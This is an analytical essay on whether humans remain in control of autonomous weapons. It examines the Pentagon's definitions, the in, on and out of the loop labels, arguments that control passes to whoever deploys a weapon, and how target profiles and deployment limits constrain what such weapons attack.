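# Are humans ever out of the loop when autonomous weapons are deployed?

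## What an autonomous weapon does, and what "the loop" means

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without further human action. American writers on the subject mostly start from the definition in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), under which a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means to use force against. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, largely regardless of how advanced the technology is. Some fairly old machines therefore qualify, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*,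 gives the example of the Phalanx gun, which has an automatic mode and which the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down missiles approaching its ships.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, and that version referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 update, quoted above, dropped the word "human", but the update also defined an operator as a person, so the change made little difference. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive again, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Countries have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

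### The steps of an attack

Any attack goes through roughly the same six steps, and a person or a machine can do each one.

| Step | A person's way of doing it | A machine's way of doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A lookout or radar operator notices an object | A radar, camera or other sensor registers an object |
| Identify | Someone judges from the available evidence what the object is and whether it is hostile | Software compares the sensor data with a stored target profile |
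| Select | Someone picks out this object as the one to attack | Software picks out an object that fits the profile |
| Decide | Someone commits to using force against it now | Software applies a rule, such as a required level of confidence |
| Fire | Someone pulls the trigger or steers the munition | The system times the shot, or the munition homes in |
| Assess | Someone checks what the shot hit and whether another is necessary | Sensors register whether the object is still there |

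Most modern weapons mix the two columns. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes one example, C-RAM, an American gun system that defends against incoming rockets, artillery and mortar rounds. The system detects and tracks the incoming round, an operator certifies it as a target, and moments later the gun fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at it. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that the human "just presses the button" that authorises the weapon to do the rest. The operator formally controls the fourth step, but the machine has prepared everything the operator decides about.

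The Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the third step, selection. A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already chosen, time the shot and home in, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft. Choosing a general class of target, or a type such as one model of tank, does not count. An officer who sends out a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model in a certain valley has set a rule for the weapon but has not selected a target in the directive's sense, so a weapon that then finds the tanks and fires is autonomous.

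The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less firm in practice than on paper. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Pentagon classes them as semi-autonomous because it assumes crews will use tactics that make the chosen target likely to be the only object in view when the seeker switches on. With different tactics, the same missile could choose among several objects. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), the Pentagon's push to build AI into its weapons has exposed wider disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

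### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than the debate over autonomous weapons. In engineering, a control loop is a cycle in which a system measures something, acts on the measurement, and measures again. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, traces the military phrase to a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965. Pedelty used only two classes of system: control systems with a human in the loop and closed-loop systems without one.

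The three classes now in use draw heavily on *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), a report that called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons and was published two days before the Pentagon issued its first directive. DiNapoli reproduces the report's definitions. A human is *in the loop* if the robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human is *on the loop* if the robot does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, the robot can select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Taken literally, that phrase describes no existing weapon, since somebody must at least switch it on. People generally use "out of the loop" to mean that nobody approves, supervises or redirects the weapon after activation, as this report does.

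A pilot who fires a guided missile at an aircraft he has picked out is in the loop. A sailor who puts Phalanx into automatic mode and watches it with a hand near the off switch is on the loop. A possible recent case of humans being out of the loop is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the drone had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian air defence commanders inferred from the wreckage that it had flown fully autonomously. Their inference leaves open how the drone came to hit what it hit, but without a link no one could have called it back.

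Sources label even these plain examples differently. The Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further human input, even if someone can stop them. The Congressional Research Service, summarising the department's directive, equates autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" and treats supervised ones as a separate category. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, classes a self-aiming rifle, for which a human selects the target, as on the loop. Under the department's definition the rifle would be semi-autonomous, which the Congressional Research Service translates as in the loop. *Warfare* classes Phalanx as out of the loop, on the ground that a person's ability to monitor and react is so much poorer than the machine's.

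The disagreement about Phalanx is over what counts as supervision. Someone who looks at the system's design will call the person beside the off switch a supervisor, but someone who considers what that person could do in the time available may not. Human Rights Watch took the second view in 2012, arguing that weapons with only limited supervision belonged with those out of the loop. *Warfare* also discusses a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area, and concludes that a commander's ability to turn it off does not make it a supervised weapon, because the gun both selects and engages targets. That conclusion is based on what the gun does, whereas whether anyone is watching and could reach the switch before the next shot depends on the crew and the situation.

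### Where the loop is drawn

A deeper difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on how much supervision is enough, because a loop is a process and somebody has to say where it begins and ends. DiNapoli explains this with adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it detects an obstruction ahead. The same driver in the same car can be in the loop or on it, depending on how the process is defined. If the process is driving the car, including steering and choosing to turn the cruise control on or off, the driver is in the loop. If the process is only regulating speed and distance, the driver is on the loop, monitoring a system that does this by itself.

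His military example concerns the uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside piloted fighters. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2022 that the crewed aircraft would be "essentially calling plays" for the others, like a coach in American football. One can put this pilot in any of the three places:

- in the loop, if the process includes the order that sets the wingmen going;
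- on the loop, if the process is the wingmen's own flying and fighting, which the pilot follows from nearby;
- out of the loop, if an initial order counts for nothing once the machines carry it out. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, describes a human who gives only an initial order in this way.

DiNapoli himself doubts that calling a play puts anyone in the loop. He adds that a wingman might briefly leave its mission to deal with a sudden threat to the piloted aircraft, an action the pilot never called.

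Weapons without any modern AI raise the same problem. Joseph Chapa (2024), in an essay for the magazine Providence, describes an attack with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot uses the aircraft's radar to find a track, establishes that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track, calculates an intercept course and destroys the target. The human is out of the loop if the loop is only the calculation of the course, but in it if the loop includes the decision to release the missile at that track. Chapa concludes that the answer "depends entirely upon where we draw the loop", and that many people who use the phrase never say where they draw it.

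Defining the loop too broadly or too narrowly doesn't help much in telling one weapon from another. James Baker, whom DiNapoli cites, argues that with AI a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. By that definition, humans could never be out of the loop, even with the drone in Zaporizhzhia. If the loop meant something as narrow as steering a missile, humans would be out of the loop for weapons that hardly anyone calls autonomous.

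It is more useful to draw the loop around a single engagement, one use of force against one target, and ask what a person does within it. The AMRAAM pilot is then in the loop because he approved an attack on that particular aircraft. The play-calling pilot is in the loop when he points the wingmen at a formation he picked out himself. He is on the loop when they choose their own targets while he watches and can call them off, and out of the loop when they have flown beyond his view or radio range. The label can therefore change during a flight, which seems right.

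This convention does not show that control matters most in the single engagement, and Horowitz would deny that it does. He distinguishes the tactical level, where one weapon engages one target, from the operational level, where a commander approves a mission and sends forces into the field. A person may be absent at the tactical level but present at the operational level. He thinks that confusing the two has led even senior officials to cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy does not contain for conventional weapons. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, would drop the term "loop" and speak of human judgement instead. DiNapoli would drop it too, but prefers "meaningful human control". The US government has resisted that phrase because, according to Horowitz, it implies closer supervision than many existing precision weapons receive.

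### Two positions and three questions

On one view, people remain in control of autonomous weapons because they decide whether to use them, against what, where and for how long. The machine only carries out a decision that an accountable commander has already made, much as a guided missile does.

The opposing view is that deciding to deploy a weapon does not give a person control over the attacks that follow, because the deployer does not know which objects the weapon will find or what will be near them. A supervisor cannot make up for this if the weapon fires faster than a person can judge, or if it fires hours after launch and is out of contact.

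People who hold these views often misunderstand each other, because "was a human involved?" can mean at least three things. One is whether something a person did helped cause the attack. In that sense, a human is involved in every attack by an existing weapon, as Baker's argument about code and deployment establishes, but the argument establishes little else. A person can help cause something without foreseeing it, as when someone leaves a gate open without knowing there is a dog inside, and the dog gets out and bites a passerby.

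A person controls an attack to the extent that what the weapon hits depends on that person's informed choice, and that the person could have chosen otherwise in time. In 2014 Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons, imagined an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. DiNapoli uses the case to show that being in the loop guarantees very little. The operator approves and helps cause every shot, but has no control over who dies. DiNapoli also cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, whose conditions for a legitimate lethal decision this operator does not meet. Asaro requires a trained and well-informed human who is accountable for the decision and has enough time to deliberate. The fire-button case leaves open the possibility that someone absent at the moment of firing could have exercised control earlier, through the limits put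 on the weapon.

Whether someone must answer for an attack, before a court or a superior, is another separate question, because institutions can settle it by rule. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the US position is that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the system. A state can apply that rule even if none of these people could have prevented a given attack. Horowitz writes that there is always a human responsible for the use of force, but it would take a further argument to show that a human also controls it.

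People can also be held responsible for events they only partly controlled. On August 21, 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew's mistakes and complacency, and later charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. The civilian National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system made those mistakes more likely. Steering control had moved from one station to another without the crew intending it, and they could not work out in time who had it. DiNapoli presents this as a case of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on the human nearest to the machine. According to the press account he cites, nobody who developed the steering system or put it into service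 has faced any known consequences.

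## The argument that whoever deploys the weapon controls it

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, gave an early legal defence of the view that people stay in control of autonomous weapons. The two men, both at the US Naval War College, were answering *Losing Humanity*, the Human Rights Watch report of the year before, and they concluded that humans are never really out of the loop. Military writers, a former Pentagon official and a philosopher have since made versions of the same argument. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

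1. Nobody can use an autonomous weapon without deciding how to program it and when and where to send it.
2. Those decisions fix what the weapon may attack, and the machine afterwards only applies them.
3. The judgements that the law demands of an attacker can come at this earlier stage.
4. Controlling an attack does not require anyone to approve or watch it, as many ordinary weapons show.

On this argument, whoever deploys the weapon controls its attacks. Hardly anyone disputes that people program and launch existing autonomous weapons. The disagreement is over how much control those acts give people over the attacks that follow.

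### Making the decision earlier

The law of war requires judgements that cannot be reduced to a formula. For example, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that machines are unlikely to make such judgements for the foreseeable future, but they argue that people will go on making them, sometimes earlier in the process. They were replying to scholars who had inferred that autonomous weapons could not comply with the law.

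One occasion is programming, when people can set the maximum civilian harm that a weapon may cause in destroying a tank. Schmitt and Thurnher think that one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. When the weapon finds a tank, its software estimates the likely harm nearby and holds fire if the estimate exceeds the limit. Schmitt and Thurnher are confident that software can make this estimate, since armed forces already have a standard method that uses objective data. A person has already answered the hard question of how much destroying a tank is worth. If destroying a tank would no longer justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, and nobody can adjust the setting, the commander should not deploy the weapon.

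Schmitt and Thurnher treat the commander's order to send the weapon into battle as the decisive moment. The commander has to understand the weapon's range and blast radius, and the values that other people have built into its settings. The legal question is then whether the order was reasonable, which depends on how many of the relevant features of the place the weapon could assess, how accurately it could assess them, and how quickly the place was changing.

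They caution that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Planners may have relied on a study of how people in the area usually move about, and those habits change. Underwater, or where the enemy is jamming communications, the launch will probably be the last chance to exercise any judgement. By their own account, the deployer's decision matters less as the mission goes on.

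Horowitz applies similar reasoning to weapons that the United States might build. In one scenario, a commander authorises an air battle in a place where communications don't work, and an operator launches a missile that then switches on its seeker, looks for a target with computer vision, and destroys what it identifies. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz says the human decisions are the same as with today's AMRAAM and the only difference is a smarter seeker. This comparison overlooks another possible difference. In Chapa's account, the AMRAAM pilot establishes that a particular track is hostile before releasing the missile, but Horowitz does not say that the operator of the new missile has picked out any particular aircraft.

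In Horowitz's next scenario, which he calls harder, a later generation of the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen has orders to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone, and the aircraft launch missiles whenever they identify a bomber. With the missile, he pointed to the judgement of both a commander and an operator, but here he names only the commander who approved the mission. An autonomous tank would be harder still, because it could meet so many kinds of situation and target. He expects that it would need a good deal of human oversight and a narrower range of missions. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly when the battlefield is "cleaner". So even in his view, the value of the commander's decision depends on how well the commander can anticipate what the weapon will meet.

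### "Human starts the loop"

The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* (2018) and a nearly identical article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, call "human out of the loop" a bad definition because no weapon delivers force without any human input. They propose "human starts the loop" instead, since people set the parameters and then activate the weapon. Their examples include smart sea mines, advanced torpedoes and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies to an area chosen before launch and hunts there for specified targets.

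The case for accepting such weapons rests mostly on speed. Against several incoming missiles, some of them supersonic, a person who has to approve each shot will be too slow, and a person who only watches will often intervene too late. On this view, it is better to focus on choosing the right settings beforehand. The crews of Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, already set its parameters before they deploy, and would choose different ones for the crowded Persian Gulf than for the open Pacific. They work hard on these settings because, although they supervise the system in its automatic mode, they know they may not be fast enough to stop it.

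*The National Interest* limits the proposal to engagements where time is critical. For drone strikes, where operators have minutes or hours to decide, the article calls a human in the loop "the only acceptable system". Starting the loop therefore looks like a second-best form of control, for situations in which better forms fail. If it gave people as much control as approving each attack, there would be no reason to insist on approval whenever there is time for it.

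Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* gives a different reason for not requiring an operator's approval. The requirement would stop the weapon from engaging targets independently, and one of the main benefits of autonomy is that it removes slow human thinking from this stage of the attack. That may be a good reason to do without approval, but it concerns the weapon's usefulness and doesn't show that the commander's earlier decision provides as much control as approval would.

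### The policy loop and the firing loop

Sean Welsh described the human role more precisely in The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, separating the definition of the rules a weapon follows from their execution when it fires. He called the first the policy loop, which comes before the firing loop of selecting and engaging targets. The usual labels "in", "on" and "off" the loop describe only the firing loop, but Welsh thinks they apply to the policy loop as well.

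In Welsh's account, Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has people in both loops. Programmers write the rules by which it selects targets, and an operator presses a button to confirm each engagement. Phalanx also follows rules that people wrote, but it fires unless someone presses an abort button. A mine has no one in the firing loop, though people still decided what would set it off. Skynet, the fictional computer of the *Terminator* films, has no human in either loop. Welsh wrote the article after a debate at the World Economic Forum in which Roger Carr, then chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, objected to machines that would decide whom, how and where to fight. Welsh takes Carr to be objecting to a machine that devised its own targeting rules.

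Wood (2026), writing in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, builds on Welsh's distinction and argues that meaningful human control depends on the policy loop. The deployer can choose a weapon with a short range or a small warhead, restrict where and when it operates, and specify which sensor readings count as a target. Each restriction limits what the weapon can do. Wood therefore argues that a weapon nobody can contact after launch can still be under the control of the person who set its rules.

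Welsh, however, wanted humans in both loops wherever the pace of battle permits, with exceptions for mines and fast defensive guns. He also wanted a pre-emptive ban on taking humans out of the policy loop. He considered setting the rules necessary for control, but not a substitute for supervising the firing.

Wood goes further on the grounds that the stricter standard rules out too much. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have demanded human control over individual attacks, which Wood calls a ban in disguise. This demand would exclude anti-missile systems that have protected ships and vehicles for years. It might even exclude a munition that scatters several warheads, because whoever fires it cannot foresee the exact conditions when the warheads disperse.

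The examples show that people accept some weapons without controlling each engagement. But people may accept a gun that shoots down missiles because it rarely endangers anyone else, not because they think its crew controls every burst. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) hold roughly this view. They think milder forms of human control may be enough for certain defensive weapons and for others that operate in very limited environments. They also call a Dutch approach deeply problematic to the extent that it leaves a weapon unrestrained after deployment, especially where there are civilians.

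### Extending one's will or handing it over

Wood adds to the argument a distinction between "will-extending" and "will-offloading" systems. He says a machine has no will and decides nothing; it takes in data and carries out a process. It extends a person's will if that person understands it well enough to use it responsibly and reliably for their own purpose. For example, a soldier might want to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and launch a weapon that can do that. The weapon would then hit each armoured vehicle because the soldier wanted it destroyed.

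Wood thinks this holds even if the weapon sometimes hits a civilian bulldozer, as long as the soldier knew of the risk and took precautions. He compares the soldier to someone who throws a grenade into a building that the enemy is shooting from and that may have civilians inside. If the grenade kills civilians, Wood thinks the thrower still controlled the grenade, though not everything that followed from throwing it.

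People offload their will when they defer to a machine instead of deciding for themselves. Wood's main example is the decision-support system, software that recommends targets to people who then formally approve them. Because the recommendation comes first, it shapes their deliberation, and they may come to trust the machine more than themselves. If they do, they have no meaningful control, even though they approve every strike. A person in the loop can therefore have less control than someone who planned an attack carefully and then let the weapon operate on its own.

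Wood considers the objection that an officer who sets the parameters of a recommendation system and tells analysts to follow its output seems to be doing the same thing as someone who deploys an autonomous weapon. He answers that the deployer has to think through the whole engagement in advance, including who else might be there, knowing that the weapon will soon be out of reach. With the recommendation system, the humans get involved only after the machine has produced its output.

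This describes a conscientious deployer and a passive analyst, but the roles could be reversed. An analyst may check each recommendation against other evidence, and Wood accepts that some decision-support systems leave people's judgement intact. A deployer may keep the manufacturer's default settings, or send the weapon wherever a planning program suggests. By Wood's criterion, that deployer has handed over their will before the weapon takes off. "Will-extending" therefore better describes how someone uses a system than a type of system. Wood presents the distinction as a brief first look and leaves the full account for later work.

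### Control shared among many people

"The deployer" may be more than one person. Merel Ekelhof, who researched military targeting at VU University Amsterdam, thinks it is a mistake to look for control in any one person, even with ordinary weapons. Her example, in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is a routine attack in which an F-16 drops GPS-guided bombs on a military compound.

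Before take-off the pilot receives a package that describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the estimated harm to civilians, and the recommended weapons. The night is cloudy with heavy rain, so the pilot will probably never see the target. The pilot's job is mainly to fly within the bomb's range of the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence or assess whether the attack is lawful, because intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already done so.

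In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) suggests that it would be better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions than whether pressing the switch amounts to meaningful control. NATO spreads these decisions over a cycle of six phases. Before the cycle begins, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, sets political goals and approves broad sets of targets. A joint force commander turns the goals into military objectives and tasks. Staff then analyse, vet and rank particular targets, so people have often selected a target before anyone works out which weapon to use. Ekelhof drew on courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, and reports that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

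Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already applied this to autonomous weapons. He concluded that a state could lawfully use them in many situations if it followed steps like NATO's and people still made the critical decisions about when and how to use them in the circumstances at the time.

According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, control may be nearly impossible to find at the time of use but easier to find over the weapon's whole life, including the earlier political decisions, research, design and testing. However, the engineers who test a seeker do not know where or when it will be used. They can make the weapon more reliable in general, but somebody else has to judge whether it suits a particular place on a particular day.

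Ekelhof's account is a good reply to anyone who thinks that control lies with whoever pulls the trigger, but it supports the deployer's case less than it may seem to. The F-16 pilot did not need to know much because other people had found, examined and approved that specific compound. When a weapon finds its own targets, the staff may have approved a type of target, an area and a time, but nobody in the organisation has examined the object that the weapon hits, and dividing up the work does not supply that knowledge. Ekelhof thinks that autonomous technology could lead to a loss of human control but need not, and that it might even increase control by giving people a better picture of the battlefield.

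### Landmines have deployers too

The argument may prove too much, because it also applies to anti-personnel mines. Somebody designed each mine to explode under a certain weight, and somebody chose where to bury it. If having a deployer is enough for control, a soldier who lays a mine controls the death of a farmer who steps on it years later. Few people would find that kind of control reassuring. A 1997 treaty bans its member states from using anti-personnel mines, and *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) treats these mines as one historical precedent for the problem of autonomous weapons.

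Defenders of this argument can't easily exclude mines by definition. Wood counts fully mechanical systems as autonomous. *The National Interest* says that even primitive mines are weapons for which a human starts the loop, and Welsh likewise places people in the policy loop for mines but off the firing loop.

They can reply that some mines give their users much more control than others. A crude mine has essentially one setting. An engineer can set the trigger weight of an anti-tank mine so high that only heavy vehicles set it off, and can program a smart sea mine to respond to the sound, magnetism and water pressure typical of one kind of ship. Wood's example of a mine that people can use responsibly is the anti-tank mine. Schmitt and Thurnher don't apply their caveat about time to mines, but by their standard a buried mine is about the worst case possible, because nobody updates it and the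 place around it keeps changing, sometimes until long after the war has ended.

I think this reply works, but the defenders can no longer say that a weapon is under control because somebody deployed it. The deployer's control now depends on how finely the settings discriminate and how old the deployer's information is. The settings can be very coarse and the information badly out of date.

### Starting and controlling

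Suppose a farmer ploughs a strip around a field so that fire can't spread, then burns off the stubble on a still day. He controls what burns. If he lights the same field in a high wind, he loses that control, even though he still strikes the match and wants to burn only the stubble.

Roff and Moyes (2016) argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that an operator who presses a fire button without a clear awareness of what is going on has no substantive control. If that is true of a person who is present at the attack, it seems equally true of a person who presses a "launch" button some hours before with just as little awareness.

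The usual answer is that nobody controls a bullet once it has left the gun. Wood points to long-range artillery and missiles that guide themselves after launch, and says that distance in space or time does not by itself undermine control, though it may call for more precautions. If a gust of wind were enough to deprive a rifleman of meaningful control, the concept would have little use.

But not knowing exactly where a shot will land is different from not knowing what the weapon will shoot at. A rifleman may miss the target he has chosen, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose the wrong target and hit it. Wood's grenade is a better comparison than the bullet, since the soldier throwing it doesn't know who is in the building. But the soldier has just seen gunfire from the windows, and the grenade explodes within seconds in the room it was thrown into. A weapon that searches a small area for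 a few minutes, soon after someone has looked the area over, is fairly similar. If it searches a large district for most of a day, the deployer knows much less about what it will encounter than the soldier knows about the building.

Another answer drops the demand for control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that as machines become more autonomous, the human role moves from control to command. Many Western armed forces practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. People still regard a general who orders the capture of a bridge as involved in the operation, even though the general does not control every shot.

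Command of that sort relies on the people who receive the orders. A lieutenant who finds a wedding party on the bridge understands what the general would want, and can wait or ask. If nobody has provided for the wedding party in an autonomous weapon's settings, the general's intentions will not affect what the weapon does. Hepworth and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They consider whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on context.

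In discussing accountability, Schmitt and Thurnher concede that a human might not be in control of a particular engagement, though someone may still be responsible for it. So when they say that humans are never really out of the loop, they mean that humans make the judgements the law requires and answer for them, not that humans control every engagement.

### Tracking, tracing and a thermostat

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a more demanding standard in 2018. They started from an account of "guidance control" by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. Wood summarises the two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived for machines:

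- **Tracking.** The system must respond, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. These include plain facts such as whether an object is a tank.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

They concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because such weapons can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally where they operate.

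Wood replies with the example of his office thermostat, which keeps the room at the 72 degrees Fahrenheit he sets. Suppose a colleague is coming to a meeting and has a medical condition that could make them ill in a cold room. Wood then has a moral reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat does not detect this reason, but he says it is still under his control. To answer the complaint that a thermostat is merely automatic, he imagines a more sophisticated one that senses how warm he feels and uses machine learning to get better at this. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague suffers. Wood says he would be at fault for forgetting about his colleague, even if he could change the setting only early in the morning. He adds that international law requires the people who use weapons, not the weapons themselves, to respond to reasons.

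This last point seems right to me. If tracking were a condition on the device alone, nobody would control a hammer. But the thermostat example shows less about weapons than Wood wants it to. In his story, the host knew that his colleague was coming and forgot. Suppose instead that the colleague turns up unannounced at noon, when nobody can change the setting any more. The host has not been negligent, and he still controls the thermostat in that it does what he set it to do, but he has no control over whether his colleague sits in the cold. A family that drives into the target area after launch is in the colleague's position, and Wood's example gives no reason to say the deployer controls what happens to them.

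Wood counts the sophisticated thermostat as controlled, even though it apparently goes on learning while it is in use. He rules out such learning for weapons, but doesn't explain why it leaves control intact in a thermostat and not in a weapon. Perhaps the stakes make the difference, but high stakes are a reason to demand more control, and they don't show that control has disappeared.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to if tracking applies to the people and the weapon together. A deployer who sends an anti-ship weapon into an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes has considered the relevant reasons, and they are unlikely to change before the weapon has finished. In a town, new reasons constantly arise. The deployer can't respond to them because the weapon is out of reach, and the weapon can't because nobody has programmed it to. A competent deployer who understood the weapon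 and the place would seem to satisfy the tracing condition. Wood would agree that a deployer without that understanding fails it.

### Never out of the loop, or not necessarily

Wood attaches several conditions to his conclusion. Deployers must be competent, meaning they know the system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to set limits that narrow this down. He says explicitly that deploying the weapon does not by itself amount to meaningful control. He assumes that everyone involved is acting in good faith and trying to obey the law. The weapon must not learn in the field, because he considers ultimate human control over its program crucial. He also thinks responsible use will require narrow limits on area and time. He does not claim to have made a positive case for using such weapons.

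These conditions are sensible, but they limit what the argument shows. Wood writes in his abstract that off-the-loop systems can extend their users' wills and that this makes them "inherently subject to meaningful human control". The rest of the article supports only the first claim. If control depends on the deployer's competence, it isn't inherent in the weapon, and some deployers will lack it.

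The article's claims are also in some tension with each other. Wood says that a man who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. Yet he also says that control requires knowing how to use a system well enough to foresee the outcomes, and the man doesn't know where his bullets will land. Separating control of a weapon from control of what it hits removes the tension. The man controls the gun but not what it hits, which is the kind of control that matters to anyone below.

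The assumption of good faith is reasonable in an article about whether people can use these weapons permissibly. Wood argues that there is no point in discussing rules if one assumes that people will ignore them. But whether humans are ever out of the loop depends partly on what people actually do. Some deployers are careless, badly trained or indifferent to the law, so one can't answer the question by considering only those who do their job well.

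Schmitt and Thurnher also qualify their "never", which holds "absent dramatic improvements in artificial intelligence". They paired it with a prediction that, at least for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons would attack only targets that met predetermined criteria, in areas set by human operators. They also expected future weapons to learn by observing their surroundings, a capability that Wood's conditions exclude. Welsh evidently thought that humans could be out of the policy loop, since he asked for that to be banned.

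The argument supports a weak claim and a stronger one. The weak claim is that people always play some part in what an existing autonomous weapon does, because they programmed it and sent it out, which is also true of the mine under the farmer's field. The stronger claim is that people can be in the loop even when they can't approve or watch an attack, because good decisions beforehand can give them real control over what the weapon hits. Wood makes a fairly strong case for this, at least where the deployer knows the place well and the mission is short. But if a soldier doesn't understand a drone's recognition software and launches it into a town he has no recent information about, he doesn't control whom it kills, even though he started the loop and accepted the rules the drone will follow.

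## How deployment parameters limit what a weapon can attack

Before deployers activate an autonomous weapon, they can limit what it attacks, where, for how long and with how much explosive. Wood thinks these deployment parameters can amount to control. Even if he is wrong, they still limit what the weapon can hit once nobody can reach it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) remark in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military software, that people can rarely tell from a system alone whether using it is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more.

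Sari (2026) describes target selection as a gradual narrowing, in which people apply one criterion after another to a pool of candidates. Deployment parameters continue this narrowing inside the weapon. Target profiles, agreement between sensors, confidence thresholds and no-strike lists depend on the weapon recognising what its sensors detect. Limits on area, time, number of engagements and warhead size can still hold even if the weapon recognises nothing correctly.

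### Target profiles

Every weapon that finds its own targets needs a target profile, which is the set of conditions under which the system will apply force (Moyes, 2019, *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*).

Some profiles are very simple, like the trigger weight of a landmine. Article 36, Moyes's organisation, calls weight a very crude way of telling things apart. Anti-missile systems may combine a radar signature with a certain speed and direction.

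A target profile excludes objects that lack the required characteristics. For example, a weapon that attacks only objects approaching a ship at twice the speed of sound won't attack a fishing boat, however the boat looks on radar. But a profile can't exclude a harmless object that has the same characteristics as the target. Sensors can measure weight, heat, shape and sound, but not whether a lorry belongs to an army. Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* raised this problem in 2012 about SMArt 155 and BONUS, two munitions whose sensors look for signs of military vehicles. It criticised the limited openness about the risk to civilian vehicles and noted that it was unclear how far their heat might trigger the munitions.

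Moyes adds that operators rely on the profile to understand what a weapon can do. A profile such as "heavier than 30 tonnes and on tracks" is easy enough to understand. But if software has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures, nobody can write down the conditions it applies, so operators have to rely on test results instead.

### The tank and the bulldozer

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon with millimetre-wave radar, microphones, and seismic sensors that pick up ground vibrations. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle, because these are also big, metallic, loud and heavy. Real weapons have used two of these sensing methods. The Brimstone missile uses millimetre-wave radar, and an American munition called BAT detected engines by their sound.

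A deployer who knows about this sensor weakness can compensate for it by limiting where and when the weapon is used. Wood suggests keeping it away from farmland, or sending it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be using their machines but enemy tanks would still be deployed. He thinks using it near an active construction site would probably be unacceptable.

Deployment parameters limit what a weapon can attack only as well as the deployer knows the area. For example, restricting a weapon to nighttime may not protect civilians, because farmers sometimes harvest through the night when rain is coming, and a road crew may prefer to fill craters after dark. The weapon will treat their machines as it would by day.

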